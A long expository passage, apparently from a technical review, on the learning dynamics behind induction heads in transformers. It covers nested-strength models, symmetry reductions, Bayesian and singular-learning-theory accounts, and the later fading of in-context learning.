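An induction circuit has at least three parts that depend on each other, so this result suggests a very long wait. However, the circuit is not a pure product, because softmax attention is never zero. Even an untrained head passes on an average of the tokens it can see. That average contains a faint signal, and theories of induction heads differ mainly in how they account for it.

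### Reddy's three nested strengths

Reddy's reduced model drops the weight matrices and sets the attention scores directly. It has three parameters, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* matches to the strengths of previous-token attention ($\alpha$), matching ($\beta$) and the output ($\gamma$). These strengths are nested because the result of each step goes through a softmax and into the score for the next.

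To see what nesting does, take eight labelled items and 32 possible labels, as in Reddy's network, and ignore small terms. The previous-token head puts weight $p$ on the right item, the induction head puts weight $q$ on the right label, and the model gives that label probability $P$:

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+15}, \qquad q = \frac{e^{\beta p}}{e^{\beta p}+7}, \qquad P = \frac{e^{\gamma q}}{e^{\gamma q}+31}.$$

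The table raises all three strengths together. Its last column shows $P$ if both attention steps were perfect from the start.

| Strength | $p$ | $q$ | $P$ | $P$ with perfect attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 33% | 22% | 5% | 19% |
| 4 | 78% | 77% | 41% | 64% |
| 6 | 96% | 98% | 92% | 93% |

At a strength of 2, previous-token attention has already risen from 6% to 33%, but the probability of the right label is barely above chance. That probability then rises from 5% to 92% over the next four units. Nesting makes the curve flatter at the start and steeper afterwards, so the loss barely changes at first and then drops sharply. The strengths rise at a steady rate in this calculation, but in training they would also speed each other up, as in the product model.

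A model that sets attention scores by hand does not show whether real weight matrices behave like three numbers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads*, a paper from ETH Zürich, examines this question.

### Nineteen directions, three of them in use

The Zürich group used Reddy's kind of labelling task with $N$ labelled items. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of $D$ numbers, drawn afresh for each sequence so the model can't memorise them. Each label carries a copy of its item's position vector with the two halves swapped. The swap is the same in every sequence, so the model can learn it and use it to link each label to its item.

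The transformer has two attention layers with one head each. It is simpler than a standard transformer because a single matrix replaces the query and key matrices, the heads have no value matrix, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. That leaves $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 when $D = 64$.

The group prove that training moves these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. The proof rests on three assumptions:

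- All weights start at zero.
- Each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, not over a batch.
- The data look the same after any rotation of the item and label vectors, and likewise of the position vectors.

Because of the last assumption, the average gradient can't favour any direction in the space of items. A matrix that stays the same under every rotation must be a multiple of the identity, so each block of weights that links items or labels has just one free number. Blocks that link positions have two, because they may also contain the scrambling rule. Zero weights fit this pattern, and every update preserves it. This leaves 3 free numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

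After training, three of the 19 numbers were much larger than the rest. They are the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of Reddy's model, and together they form an induction head. Training only these three gave almost the same loss curve as training the full model, so in this model the head forms without help from the other 16. A more ordinary attention-only transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices, ended up with the same pattern of weights plus some noise. This supports the simplification, although it is stronger evidence about the end of training than about the path to it.

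### Why the wait grows with the context

With only the three numbers left to train, the group could calculate when each one passes one half. They assumed infinitely small training steps, perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a query that always repeats the last item. The output strength $\gamma$ passes one half first, after a time proportional to the number of labelled items, $N$. Then $\beta$ and finally $\alpha$ do so, both after a time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling $N$ therefore makes the induction head take four times as long to form, and the group's simulations matched this prediction.

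Bietti and colleagues' small transformer learned its matrices in the same order and for the same reasons. The Zürich group also worked out the size of each signal. When attention is spread evenly over the $2N+1$ tokens, the right label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of the average, so $\gamma$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N$. The signal for $\beta$ is proportional to $1/N^2$ because it is the product of two such weights: the right item's share of the first layer's record at the last label, and the share of the second layer's attention that goes to that label. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are large, $\alpha$ grows quickly.

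This order also fits the stage at which Reddy's network guesses among the labels in its context, which a model can do with $\gamma$ alone. If every possible label appears in every context, the average contains no information about the answer, so $\gamma$ has no signal to learn from. This could explain why Reddy's network didn't reliably learn to copy when the total number of labels equaled the number in each sequence.

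### The weak correlations that end the plateau

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the plateau that Edelman and colleagues found on Markov chains, during which the model predicts from symbol counts before switching to pair counts. Their theory covers sequences that each come from a new random transition table over 10 symbols.

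One analysis used the symmetry between symbols to reduce an attention-only transformer to eight parameters plus weights for relative position. The reduced model's loss still went through a long plateau and then a sharp drop. Learning depended almost entirely on $\delta$, the previous-symbol attention in the first layer, and $\beta$, the matching strength in the second.

On the plateau both are close to zero. If one replaces sums over the sequence by their averages, the loss falls only with the product $\beta\delta$, as in the product model, and the plateau is a saddle point. But two negative numbers also have a positive product. This simple argument therefore can't explain why training always heads for positive values, which give an induction head. Gibson and colleagues calculated the small terms that the averages leave out:

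$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N},$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence and $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is about $\ln N$. The constants $I$ and $F_1$ are positive and depend only on how the tables are drawn. Each comes from a weak correlation in the data:

- **Matching.** This is a weaker form of the signal that started the matching in Bietti and colleagues' transformer. If b often follows a, the first layer's average contains slightly more a's than usual at positions that hold b, so attending to those positions when the current symbol is a brings in more b's.
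- **Previous-symbol attention.** In a random table some symbols tend to follow themselves, so a chain is slightly more likely than usual to be back at a symbol two steps later. With 10 symbols the average chance is 10.8%, compared with 10% for a symbol's average frequency. The symbol before the current one is thus a marginally better guess for the *next* symbol than one picked at random from the sequence.

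The second correlation acts through a path that copies the previous symbol straight into the prediction. The finished induction circuit doesn't use this path, so the previous-token head starts to form for a reason unrelated to its later role in induction.

Once both numbers are large enough for the softmax to matter, the loss drops suddenly. Since $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the length of the wait, which is proportional to $N/\ln N$ if the model trains only on its last prediction. If the model trains on every prediction, as language models do, the theory gives about $2N/(\ln N)^2$. Going from 256 to 1,024 symbols makes the wait about 3.2 times as long when training on the last prediction and 2.6 times as long when training on every prediction.

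Gibson and colleagues tested the account by replacing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random draw, which removes only the two-step correlation. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$ grew with the square of time because only its link to $\beta$ drove its growth. They also confirmed the $N/\ln N$ rule in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. The rule held for plain gradient descent with relative position weights. More elaborate optimisers and other position encodings introduced effects that the theory doesn't cover.

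This steady push does not depend on a lucky fluctuation or an unusual batch. That fits the data-removal experiments on Pythia, where the samples that helped induction heads form were spread evenly through training.

### One relevant token or many

One theory predicts a wait that grows as $N^2$ and the other a wait that grows as $N/\ln N$ because they add up the same per-position signal over different numbers of positions. At position $i$, the first layer's record contains the previous token with a weight of $1/i$, and the second layer gives that position about $1/N$ of its attention, so the position contributes about $1/(iN)$. In the labelling task, only one position helps, and it is near the end of the sequence, so the total is about $1/N^2$. In a Markov chain, every position contributes, and the total is $H_N/N$, or about $(\ln N)/N$.

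Repetition shortens the wait before the drop for the same reason. If the relevant pair occurs five times in a context instead of once, about five times as much signal reaches the matching strength, even though attention is still spread evenly. Zucchet and colleagues also found that longer sequences delay learning when only one token matters. Natural text probably lies between these two cases. For example, a surname may have a few earlier copies among a thousand other tokens.

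### Why some models memorise instead

Gibson and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on a fixed set of $K$ tables. A model can memorise these tables, then predict by working out which one produced the sequence and recalling its probabilities. Every model first learned to predict from symbol counts, and what it learned next depended on $K$.

| Number of tables | After the symbol-count stage |
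|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises the tables |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Forms an induction head, then slowly memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | Forms an induction head and keeps it |

The boundary at 94 comes from the kind of race that Nguyen and Reddy described, since more tables slow down memorising but not the induction head. To explain why one circuit wins outright, the researchers treat the model's prediction as a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

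$$\hat\pi = \theta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\theta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. Each circuit's gradient is also multiplied by that circuit's share. At $\theta = 0.9$, circuit $b$'s gradient is multiplied by only 0.1, so an early lead for $a$ tends to grow even if $b$ would have been better in the end.

Two interventions shifted the boundary as this account predicts. Slowing the learning of previous-symbol attention roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the second MLP the identity of the table in use, which makes memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. With 94 tables, some random starts formed the induction head early and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 updates. Nguyen and Reddy had found the same split near the threshold in their labelling task.

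The limit near 7,000 tables seems to come from the model's capacity. The researchers extrapolated it from how the delay before memorising lengthened as $K$ grew, since a model that hasn't memorised yet might still do so later. A separate estimate, based on the share of tables the models memorised, gave about 5,000. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that recalls the probabilities cut the limit tenfold, so recalling the tables seems harder than recognising them.

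Unlike a race between two speeds, a capacity limit may also explain why extra data had opposite effects above and below the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments. It would also fit their smaller model's lower threshold.

The memorising circuit has a previous-token head but no induction head. Its second attention layer averages over the whole sequence to produce a summary of which table is in use. If the summary is wide enough and there are enough different tables, a model with this circuit can also learn to predict from pair counts on new tables. Good in-context prediction on such data therefore doesn't prove that a model has an induction head.

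### Proofs that training arrives at the circuit

Some theorists have studied only whether gradient descent ends at an induction head. Nichani and colleagues (2024) proved that it does for a two-layer transformer trained in stages on sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to tokens that depend on several earlier ones, and to a model with softmax attention, several heads in the first layer and a feedforward layer.

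In their proof, three parts of the model train in turn. The feedforward layer learns which set of earlier positions to compare, each first-layer head settles on one position, and then the second layer's matching strength grows. The final model predicts by averaging the tokens that followed matching stretches of the sequence. It may compare fewer tokens than the sequence depends on, because long matches are rare. With 10 symbols and a context of 100 tokens, a given pair of symbols appears only about once.

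The proof assumes that each first-layer head starts out leaning slightly toward a different position. The order of the stages was chosen mainly to simplify the analysis. The second attention layer comes last, whereas in the Zürich group's model, where all three numbers train together, the second layer matures before the first. *Unveiling Induction Heads* reports that training everything at once reaches a similar end point. Its theorem is therefore good evidence about where training ends up, but little evidence about what causes the drop.

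Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task meant to produce the induction circuit reliably. The model sees a sequence of random vectors, then a noisy copy of one of them as the query, and must predict the vector that followed the original. That vector is independent of the match, so there is nothing to memorise, and no vector stands out until the model compares it with the query. In transformers with 2 to 32 layers that learned the task, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and both previous-token and induction scores rose during the drop. The settings changed the drop's timing and sharpness. The circuit also carried over to other data. With its attention layers frozen, a trained model learned to label Omniglot characters at 90% accuracy with at most a third of the compute that a new model needed. Recurrent and state-space models did much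 worse on the original task, even after 30 times as many training steps.

Gonon and colleagues prove a theorem about a far simpler model, in which the previous-token head and the output are perfect from the start and only the matching matrix trains. If the loss goes to zero and some technical conditions hold, the matrix grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Its direction approaches the one that best separates the right position from all others, and attention to the match approaches 100%. The theorem describes how a match sharpens after the drop. With two of the three parts already in place, the product model would predict no plateau. Gonon and colleagues list the sharp drop in deeper transformers as an open question.

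### Where a real model differs

All the models that do produce a drop have parts that learn slowly until other parts work. They become solvable by leaving things out.

| Simplification | Used by | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No softmax | The product model; Edelman and colleagues' simplified model | Softmax attention |
| One matrix for queries and keys | *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*; Gibson and colleagues; Gonon and colleagues | Separate matrices that have to agree |
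| Some parts frozen or trained in turn | Chen, Sheen and colleagues; Gonon and colleagues | All weights train together |
| All weights start at zero | *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | Random starting weights |
| Gradient averaged over all possible data | *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*; Rawal and DeWeese; Chen, Sheen and colleagues | A new batch for each update |

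Removing the softmax eliminates both the cliff and the weak signal from uniform attention. It also allows negative attention weights, which a real head can't have because softmax weights are always positive.

Fusing the query and key matrices into one leaves out their dependence on each other. In a real head, the score depends on their product, so neither matrix gets a useful gradient until the other points in a helpful direction. The value and output matrices depend on each other in the same way. By the logic of the third factor, these extra products should lengthen the wait and make it more sensitive to the starting weights. Nobody has proved this for attention, and Rawal and DeWeese's result covers only feedforward layers.

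Training the parts one at a time is a riskier simplification for a theory of sudden change. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments traced the drop to parts whose learning is held up until other parts develop, and a proof that freezes all parts but one removes this interaction by design.

Averaging over all possible data also removes batch size from the waiting times derived here. But in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, doubling the batch size cut the number of updates before induction heads formed by 23%. A larger batch could not help if the gradient were exact at every step, so noise in real gradients must account for some of the wait in language models.

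## Bayesian theories and measurements of the loss landscape

Theories of gradient descent follow the weights from one update to the next. Bayesian theories leave out the path and ask which solution is most probable once the model has seen a given amount of data. A *prior* distribution assigns a probability to every setting of the weights before training, usually favouring small weights. After $n$ training samples, Bayes' rule gives the weights $w$ the *posterior* probability

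$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior and $L(w)$ is the average loss on the samples.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another. With 100 samples, this advantage multiplies its relative probability by $e^{1}$, or 2.7. With 1,000 samples, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A solution that the prior makes very unlikely can therefore overtake a simpler one as data accumulate, and the switch can be abrupt. In these theories, the amount of data varies, not the number of updates.

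### Jumps, kinks and smooth changes

Statistical physics has precise terms for such switches. An *order parameter* is a number that summarises the state of a large system and differs clearly between its phases, such as density for water or magnetisation for iron. In a *first-order* transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a *second-order* transition it changes continuously but with a kink, as when hot iron cools past a critical temperature and its magnetisation starts to grow from zero. A *crossover* is a fast but smooth change, so it isn't a phase transition. True jumps and kinks exist only in infinitely large systems, and a finite system rounds them off.

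A jump doesn't require anything to change suddenly in the underlying equations. Let $S(m)$ be lowest at the most probable value of the order parameter $m$, and let $r$ be the condition that varies. Take first

$$S(m) = \tfrac{r}{2}m^2 + \tfrac14 m^4.$$

The minimum is at 0 while $r$ is positive and at $\pm\sqrt{-r}$ once $r$ is negative. At $r=-0.01$ the order parameter is 0.1, and at $r=-0.04$ it is 0.2, so this is a second-order transition. Now take

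$$S(m) = \tfrac{r}{2}m^2 - m^4 + \tfrac12 m^6.$$

Near $r=1$, this curve has one dip at 0 and others near $\pm 1$. The dip at 0 is the deepest until $r$ falls below 1, when the others become deeper. The most probable value therefore jumps from 0 to $\pm 1$, although the curve changes smoothly. The dip at 0 only disappears when $r$ reaches 0, so a system can stay there long after the other dips become deeper.

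### A previous-token head that appears all at once

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for a strict phase transition in the first half of the induction circuit. Their model has one attention layer with one head. It reads 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at each position. Each model trains on a fixed set of sequences, and the size of this set has the same role as temperature does for iron.

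The researchers average over all the weights that produce the same attention pattern, which leaves a probability for each pattern. The symmetry of the task then reduces the patterns that matter to two, so they write the attention matrix for a sequence of $N$ tokens as

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{N} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ attends equally to every position and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The order parameters $c_1$ and $c_G$ measure how much the head uses each pattern.

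They compared ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, so its weights can be zero or negative. Theorists often study linear attention because it is easier to analyse.

| Training sequences | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Contributes nothing | Attends evenly |
| 100 | Attends evenly | Attends evenly |
| 300 | Previous-token pattern begins to appear | Jumps towards the previous-token pattern |
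| 800 | Clear previous-token pattern | Clear previous-token pattern |

Linear attention goes through a second-order transition when it starts to attend evenly, then gradually crosses over to the previous-token pattern. The theory predicts that transition at about 23 sequences, but the description of the experiments gives about 100. Softmax attention has a single first-order transition at about 300 sequences, where the loss drops abruptly.

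A simplified calculation shows why softmax produces a jump. With 25 positions, even attention puts 4% on the previous token. To raise that share to $A$, the previous token's attention score must exceed the others by

$$s = \ln\frac{24A}{1-A}.$$

The prior gives small weights higher probability, which adds a penalty proportional to $s^2$. When data are scarce, the benefit of predicting the labels better grows roughly as $A^2$. If we ignore the term that later limits this benefit, a pattern's net advantage is $kA^2 - s^2$, where $k$ grows with the amount of data.

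| Share on previous token | Cost $s^2$ | Net advantage, $k=25$ | Net advantage, $k=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 3.2 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 10.1 | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 20.8 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 37.5 | −14.9 | −1.4 |

At $k=25$, uniform attention is best. At $k=40$, a share of 80% is best, but a share of 20% is still worse than 4%. Slightly better attention is therefore never the most probable pattern, and the optimum jumps from uniform attention to a large share. In linear attention, the weights can start from zero, where both the penalty and the benefit grow as the square of the weight. Once the benefit is larger, even a very small weight is favored, so the pattern grows continuously.

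The researchers trained ten models at each of 14 set sizes with Adam, a standard optimiser for language models. They then continued training with a noisy form of gradient descent designed to sample from the posterior. For softmax attention, both methods matched the predicted jump closely, and every Adam run found the best solution. For linear attention, the Adam runs split into two groups with different final losses, and the researchers kept only the group with the lower loss. This selection did not depend on agreement with the theory, but it leaves the runs that got stuck out of the comparison.

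The theory also predicts how the threshold depends on sequence length $N$ and vocabulary size $V$. For softmax attention, the number of sequences needed grows roughly as $N(\ln N)^2$. For linear attention, it grows as $N^{3/2}V^{1/2}$. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens would therefore multiply the number of sequences needed by about 2.4 with softmax and 2.8 with linear attention. Experiments that varied sequence length and vocabulary size agreed with the predicted boundaries, but used much shorter sequences.

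Lavie and colleagues compare the stages of linear attention with those that Edelman and colleagues found on Markov chains. The comparison is loose, because Edelman's transformers used softmax and still had a separate symbol-count stage. Lavie's softmax model attends evenly from the start and so has no such stage.

The result covers only the previous-token head, in a very wide model that has no second layer and learns from given labels instead of predicting the next token in a text. Singh and colleagues found that supplying perfect previous-token attention barely shortened the plateau of the full circuit, so a jump in this head needn't determine when induction begins. For the whole circuit, Gibson and colleagues mapped the loss of their simplified two-layer model against previous-token attention and matching strength, with the other weights set to their best values. The map is flat near zero,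 has a cliff where both strengths reach about 1, and is flat again beyond it, though a cliff in the loss is not a phase transition in the strict sense.

Lavie and colleagues infer that no observable sign precedes the onset of copying. This follows for the final states of models trained on more and more data, but within a single run weights change in small steps, so a head must pass through intermediate values on its way to the new pattern.

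### Trading loss against complexity

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies the same kind of reasoning to models that are too complicated to solve. It compares whole regions of weights, because many nearby settings may work equally well. A region's *free energy* is the negative logarithm of its total probability (up to a constant that is the same for all regions), so the most probable region has the lowest free energy. When $n$ is large,

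$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the best point of the region and $\lambda$ is its *learning coefficient*, a measure of effective complexity. The full formula also has smaller terms.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast the region of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the loss rises as $w^2$ in some direction, the acceptable range of $w$ scales as $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so this direction adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. A direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$ adds 1/4, and a completely flat one adds nothing. A model whose loss rises quadratically in each of $d$ independent parameters would therefore have $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks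 have many directions that barely affect the loss, so their $\lambda$, a measure of effective complexity, is lower.

Suppose a model can either predict without an induction circuit or use one. The circuit lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises $\lambda$ by 10. It becomes the more probable solution when

$$0.01\,n > 10 \ln n,$$

which happens at about $n = 9{,}100$. At 8,000 samples the simpler solution is still favoured by about 19,000 to 1, while at 10,000 samples the circuit is favoured by about 2,700 to 1. Neither solution has changed in the meantime. If the circuit lowered the loss by only 0.001, the switch would come near 117,000 samples.

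By this reasoning, text with more repetition should produce induction heads earlier, since copying would lower the loss further. Aoyama and colleagues' experiments with repetition supported this prediction only weakly.

### Estimating complexity at a checkpoint

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the learning coefficient through training. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a trained network, so they used a method by Lau and colleagues to estimate the *local learning coefficient* around each checkpoint.

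The method starts a random walk at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$. At each step, the gradient pulls the walk toward lower loss, random noise pushes it about, and a penalty on distance keeps it near $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $\overline{L(w)}$ is the average loss along the walk and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If $n\beta$ is 1,000, the loss at the checkpoint is 2.00 and the average along the walk is 2.03, the estimate is 30. When many directions are flat, the walk can wander without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

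Measuring the curvature of the loss would be simpler, but curvature can't distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$ from one in which it stays constant, because both have zero curvature at the minimum. In experiments on in-context regression, Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature statistics didn't show the clear stage boundaries that the learning coefficient did.

### Five stages in a small language model

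For language, the group trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They chose this architecture because Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues had studied it. They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat, which gave five stages. Separately, they measured what the model and its heads were doing.

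| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model learns which tokens commonly follow the current one |
| 2 | Position information becomes useful, and the model learns common longer phrases |
| 3 | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | Induction heads form, and prediction from context improves |
| 5 | No comparable new structure in the group's summary |

Olsson and colleagues' loss curves showed a single bump. Measuring the learning coefficient divides the same kind of training into more stages, including a separate one for previous-token heads just before the one for induction heads. Training runs with different random starts had similar stages.

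This order differs from that in several of the gradient-descent theories. In Gibson and colleagues' model, matching grows faster than previous-token attention, and in Bietti and colleagues' transformer, the first layer's attention is the last part to become useful. In those tasks, a previous-token head has little or no use except to support induction. In real text it can also help predict phrases, as in stage 2, because the last two tokens give a better prediction than the last one alone. It may therefore form early for reasons unrelated to induction.

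The order of the stages is weaker evidence for the free-energy account than it might seem. Rising complexity with falling loss is what the formula predicts, but almost any model that learns something new would also show it. Stages in which the coefficient *falls* are more informative. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes such stages in the regression models of Hoogland and colleagues and reports a similar late fall in its own models. If a solution has both a lower loss and a lower complexity, the two main terms favour it at every sample size. They therefore can't explain why it arrives late. The formula's smaller terms might, or the path of training might simply take that long to reach it. (The same trade-off between loss and complexity is also one explanation for why in-context learning can later fade.)

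### The complexity of single heads

A follow-up, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), estimates the coefficient for parts of the same two-layer language model. In one version, the random walk changes only a single head's weights. Another version measures the loss on a different kind of data to show which data a head has specialised in.

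At the start of training, the coefficient curves of all the heads look alike, and they gradually separate as the heads take on different jobs. By the end, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads and heads that match brackets, have lower coefficients than heads that memorise many short phrases. This fits the earlier explanation of why more classes favour copying over recall, since induction uses a single procedure for all tokens.

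Induction heads form after the model has learned common phrases, so low complexity alone doesn't explain when they form. The delay may occur because learning phrases lowers the loss more at first, or because the induction circuit needs two heads to work together. The coefficient of one head can't distinguish these explanations, because it is measured with the other head held fixed.

### Nucleation and the speed of formation

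A free energy ranks solutions but doesn't give the time it takes to get from one to another. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes this objection and proposes a formula for how fast circuits form. It borrows the idea of *nucleation*, the random event in which a few molecules line up well enough for a crystal to start growing. In Dong's version, a circuit forms when all its missing parts line up in the same attempt. With $K$ parts missing, the rate is proportional to $e^{-\beta K}$, where $\beta$ sets how much each missing part lowers the rate (a different quantity from the $\beta$ of the random walk). The rate also depends on the number of places where the circuit could form and how much the circuit helps on the training data.

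Dong's claims cover several abilities, but two of the tests concern induction heads. The first uses public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models. Dong fitted the formula to five Pythia models, then used the previous-token score to predict when induction would arrive in six other models, before their induction scores had risen. The median error was 5%, and ranged from 4.4% to 13% under other definitions of arrival. A placebo version that used 200 random heads had an error of 42.5%, no better than guessing.

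In the second test, small Pythia models continued training on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. The new ability appeared in all ten runs where the share of these passages exceeded a certain level, and in none of the twelve runs below it. Aoyama and colleagues had also found that no induction heads formed when too few stretches of text contained a repeated pair.

The dating result supports the idea that previous-token heads form before induction heads and predict their arrival. It is much weaker evidence for the nucleation mechanism, because the wait for a rare random event varies between runs by about as much as its average length. A dating error of 5% therefore suggests a steady process, unless the random part of the wait is short.

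The fitted constants support the same conclusion. In Dong's artificial task, each missing part makes the wait about six times as long. On the public language models, $\beta$ is about 0.23, so each missing part lengthens the wait by only about 26%. Dong concludes that real circuits form mostly through useful partial steps, not by blind search. This is close to Gibson and colleagues' theory, in which weak correlations in the data push the heads in the right direction from the start.

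The crystal analogy also depends on an assumption, which Dong states but doesn't prove, that training thoroughly explores the region around the current solution before escaping to a new one.

### Training is not sampling

The same kind of difficulty affects all Bayesian accounts of training. A posterior describes where a process ends up if it runs long enough under fixed rules. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes a training update as

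$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, P_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $P_t$ is the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient and $B_t$ is the current batch. All three change during training. A process whose rules keep changing has no fixed distribution to settle into, and a language model typically stops training long before it would settle anyway.

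Lavie and colleagues explain that gradient descent with weight decay and a little added noise samples from a Bayesian posterior if it runs long enough. Without the noise, it may get stuck in a local minimum. They trained their models with Adam and added no noise, so they had to filter out some linear-attention models that got stuck. They trained each model for up to 2,000 passes over a small, fixed set of sequences, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only once.

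Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian process as an analogy that motivates how they divide training into stages, and say that its general connection to training is not yet understood. The direct evidence they cite comes from small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), in which both Bayesian sampling and gradient descent switched abruptly between solutions.

The free-energy formula depends on the number of samples, $n$, but not on how many samples go into each update. If a critical number of samples triggered induction heads, then models trained on the same text with the same context length should form them after about the same number of tokens, whatever the batch size. Aoyama and colleagues' batch-size experiments contradict this, though a critical number of samples might still set the earliest point at which the heads can form, even if they form later.

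Measuring the learning coefficient doesn't depend on this analogy. It describes the loss around a checkpoint, whatever process led there. But the estimate has its own weaknesses:

- **Minima.** Strictly, the coefficient exists only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. Earlier work found that the estimates are still reliable at other points, but those tests used other models.
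- **Distance penalty.** The group obtained stable estimates throughout training only when the penalty that holds the walk near the checkpoint was strong enough. A stronger penalty examines a smaller region, so the result partly depends on this choice.
- **Loss function.** The theory assumes independent samples. A language model's loss adds up predictions for overlapping stretches of the same text. The group tested a version of the loss without this overlap, which changed the estimates little.
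- **Boundaries.** Where a stage begins depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau.

These choices affect the exact dates and values more than the order of the stages, which the researchers also checked by measuring the heads directly. The measurements show that previous-token heads formed before induction heads in this model, but not that the change in complexity caused either to form.

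## In-context learning that appears and then fades in small models

An induction circuit can form and then disappear if training continues, as it did in some of the Markov-chain models that Gibson and colleagues trained. Researchers call this *transience*. Most experiments on it use small models and artificial tasks that a model can solve by either copying or recall.

### Training past the peak

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated an experiment that Chan and colleagues had run for 500,000 steps, this time training for up to 50 million. They again used a 12-layer transformer and settings that had strongly favoured copying, with 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each and only bursty sequences. Copying therefore always worked, and recall could also work because each class kept its label.

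Accuracy on the copying test was still rising at 500,000 steps. It then peaked and gradually declined until the model had lost the ability, while accuracy on the recall test slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so the loss alone didn't show the change. The model saw at most 1.6 billion of about $10^{27}$ possible sequences, so it can't have switched to memorising whole sequences.

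Some of Chan and colleagues' models had also gradually moved away from copying, but copying couldn't solve all of their training sequences. In the longer runs, copying could solve all of them, and it still faded.

The group varied the model and the data, with two random starts for each setting:

| Change | Peak of copying | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About equally steep |
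| Wider embeddings | Higher | Gentler |
| More classes | Higher | Gentler |
| More drawings per class (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| Zipfian class frequencies, exponent 1 | Much later | Gentle |
| Zipfian class frequencies, exponent 2 | None | None |

More drawings per class help only up to a point. When the total was fixed at 256,000 images, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160.

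The fading doesn't seem to depend on images. The group replaced them with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA language models, sorted into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens each. Copying was harder to get started and peaked lower than with images, but wherever it appeared, it faded, and sooner.

### What replaces copying

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the fading in a two-layer attention-only transformer to find out what replaces the induction circuit. Their task has 12,800 classes, and each context contains only two labelled images, one of them from the query's class.

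The model used the context as a list of possible answers and its weights to choose among them, instead of switching to ordinary recall. Singh and colleagues call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*, or constrained recall for short. If the right label was missing from the context, the model was correct only 0.08% of the time at the end of a long run, compared with about 0.008% by chance. If the right label was there but attached to the wrong image, the model preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time.

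Suppose that class X always had the label 24 in training and class Y the label 25. The query is X in each row:

| Context | Copying | Ordinary recall | Constrained recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y with their labels swapped | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Two other classes, one of them labelled 24 | No match | 24 | 24 |
| Two other classes, neither labelled 24 | No match | 24 | No answer |

Copying and constrained recall coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences (roughly 94,000 to 625,000 updates). During that time, the model's answers to sequences with swapped labels shifted from 25 to 24.

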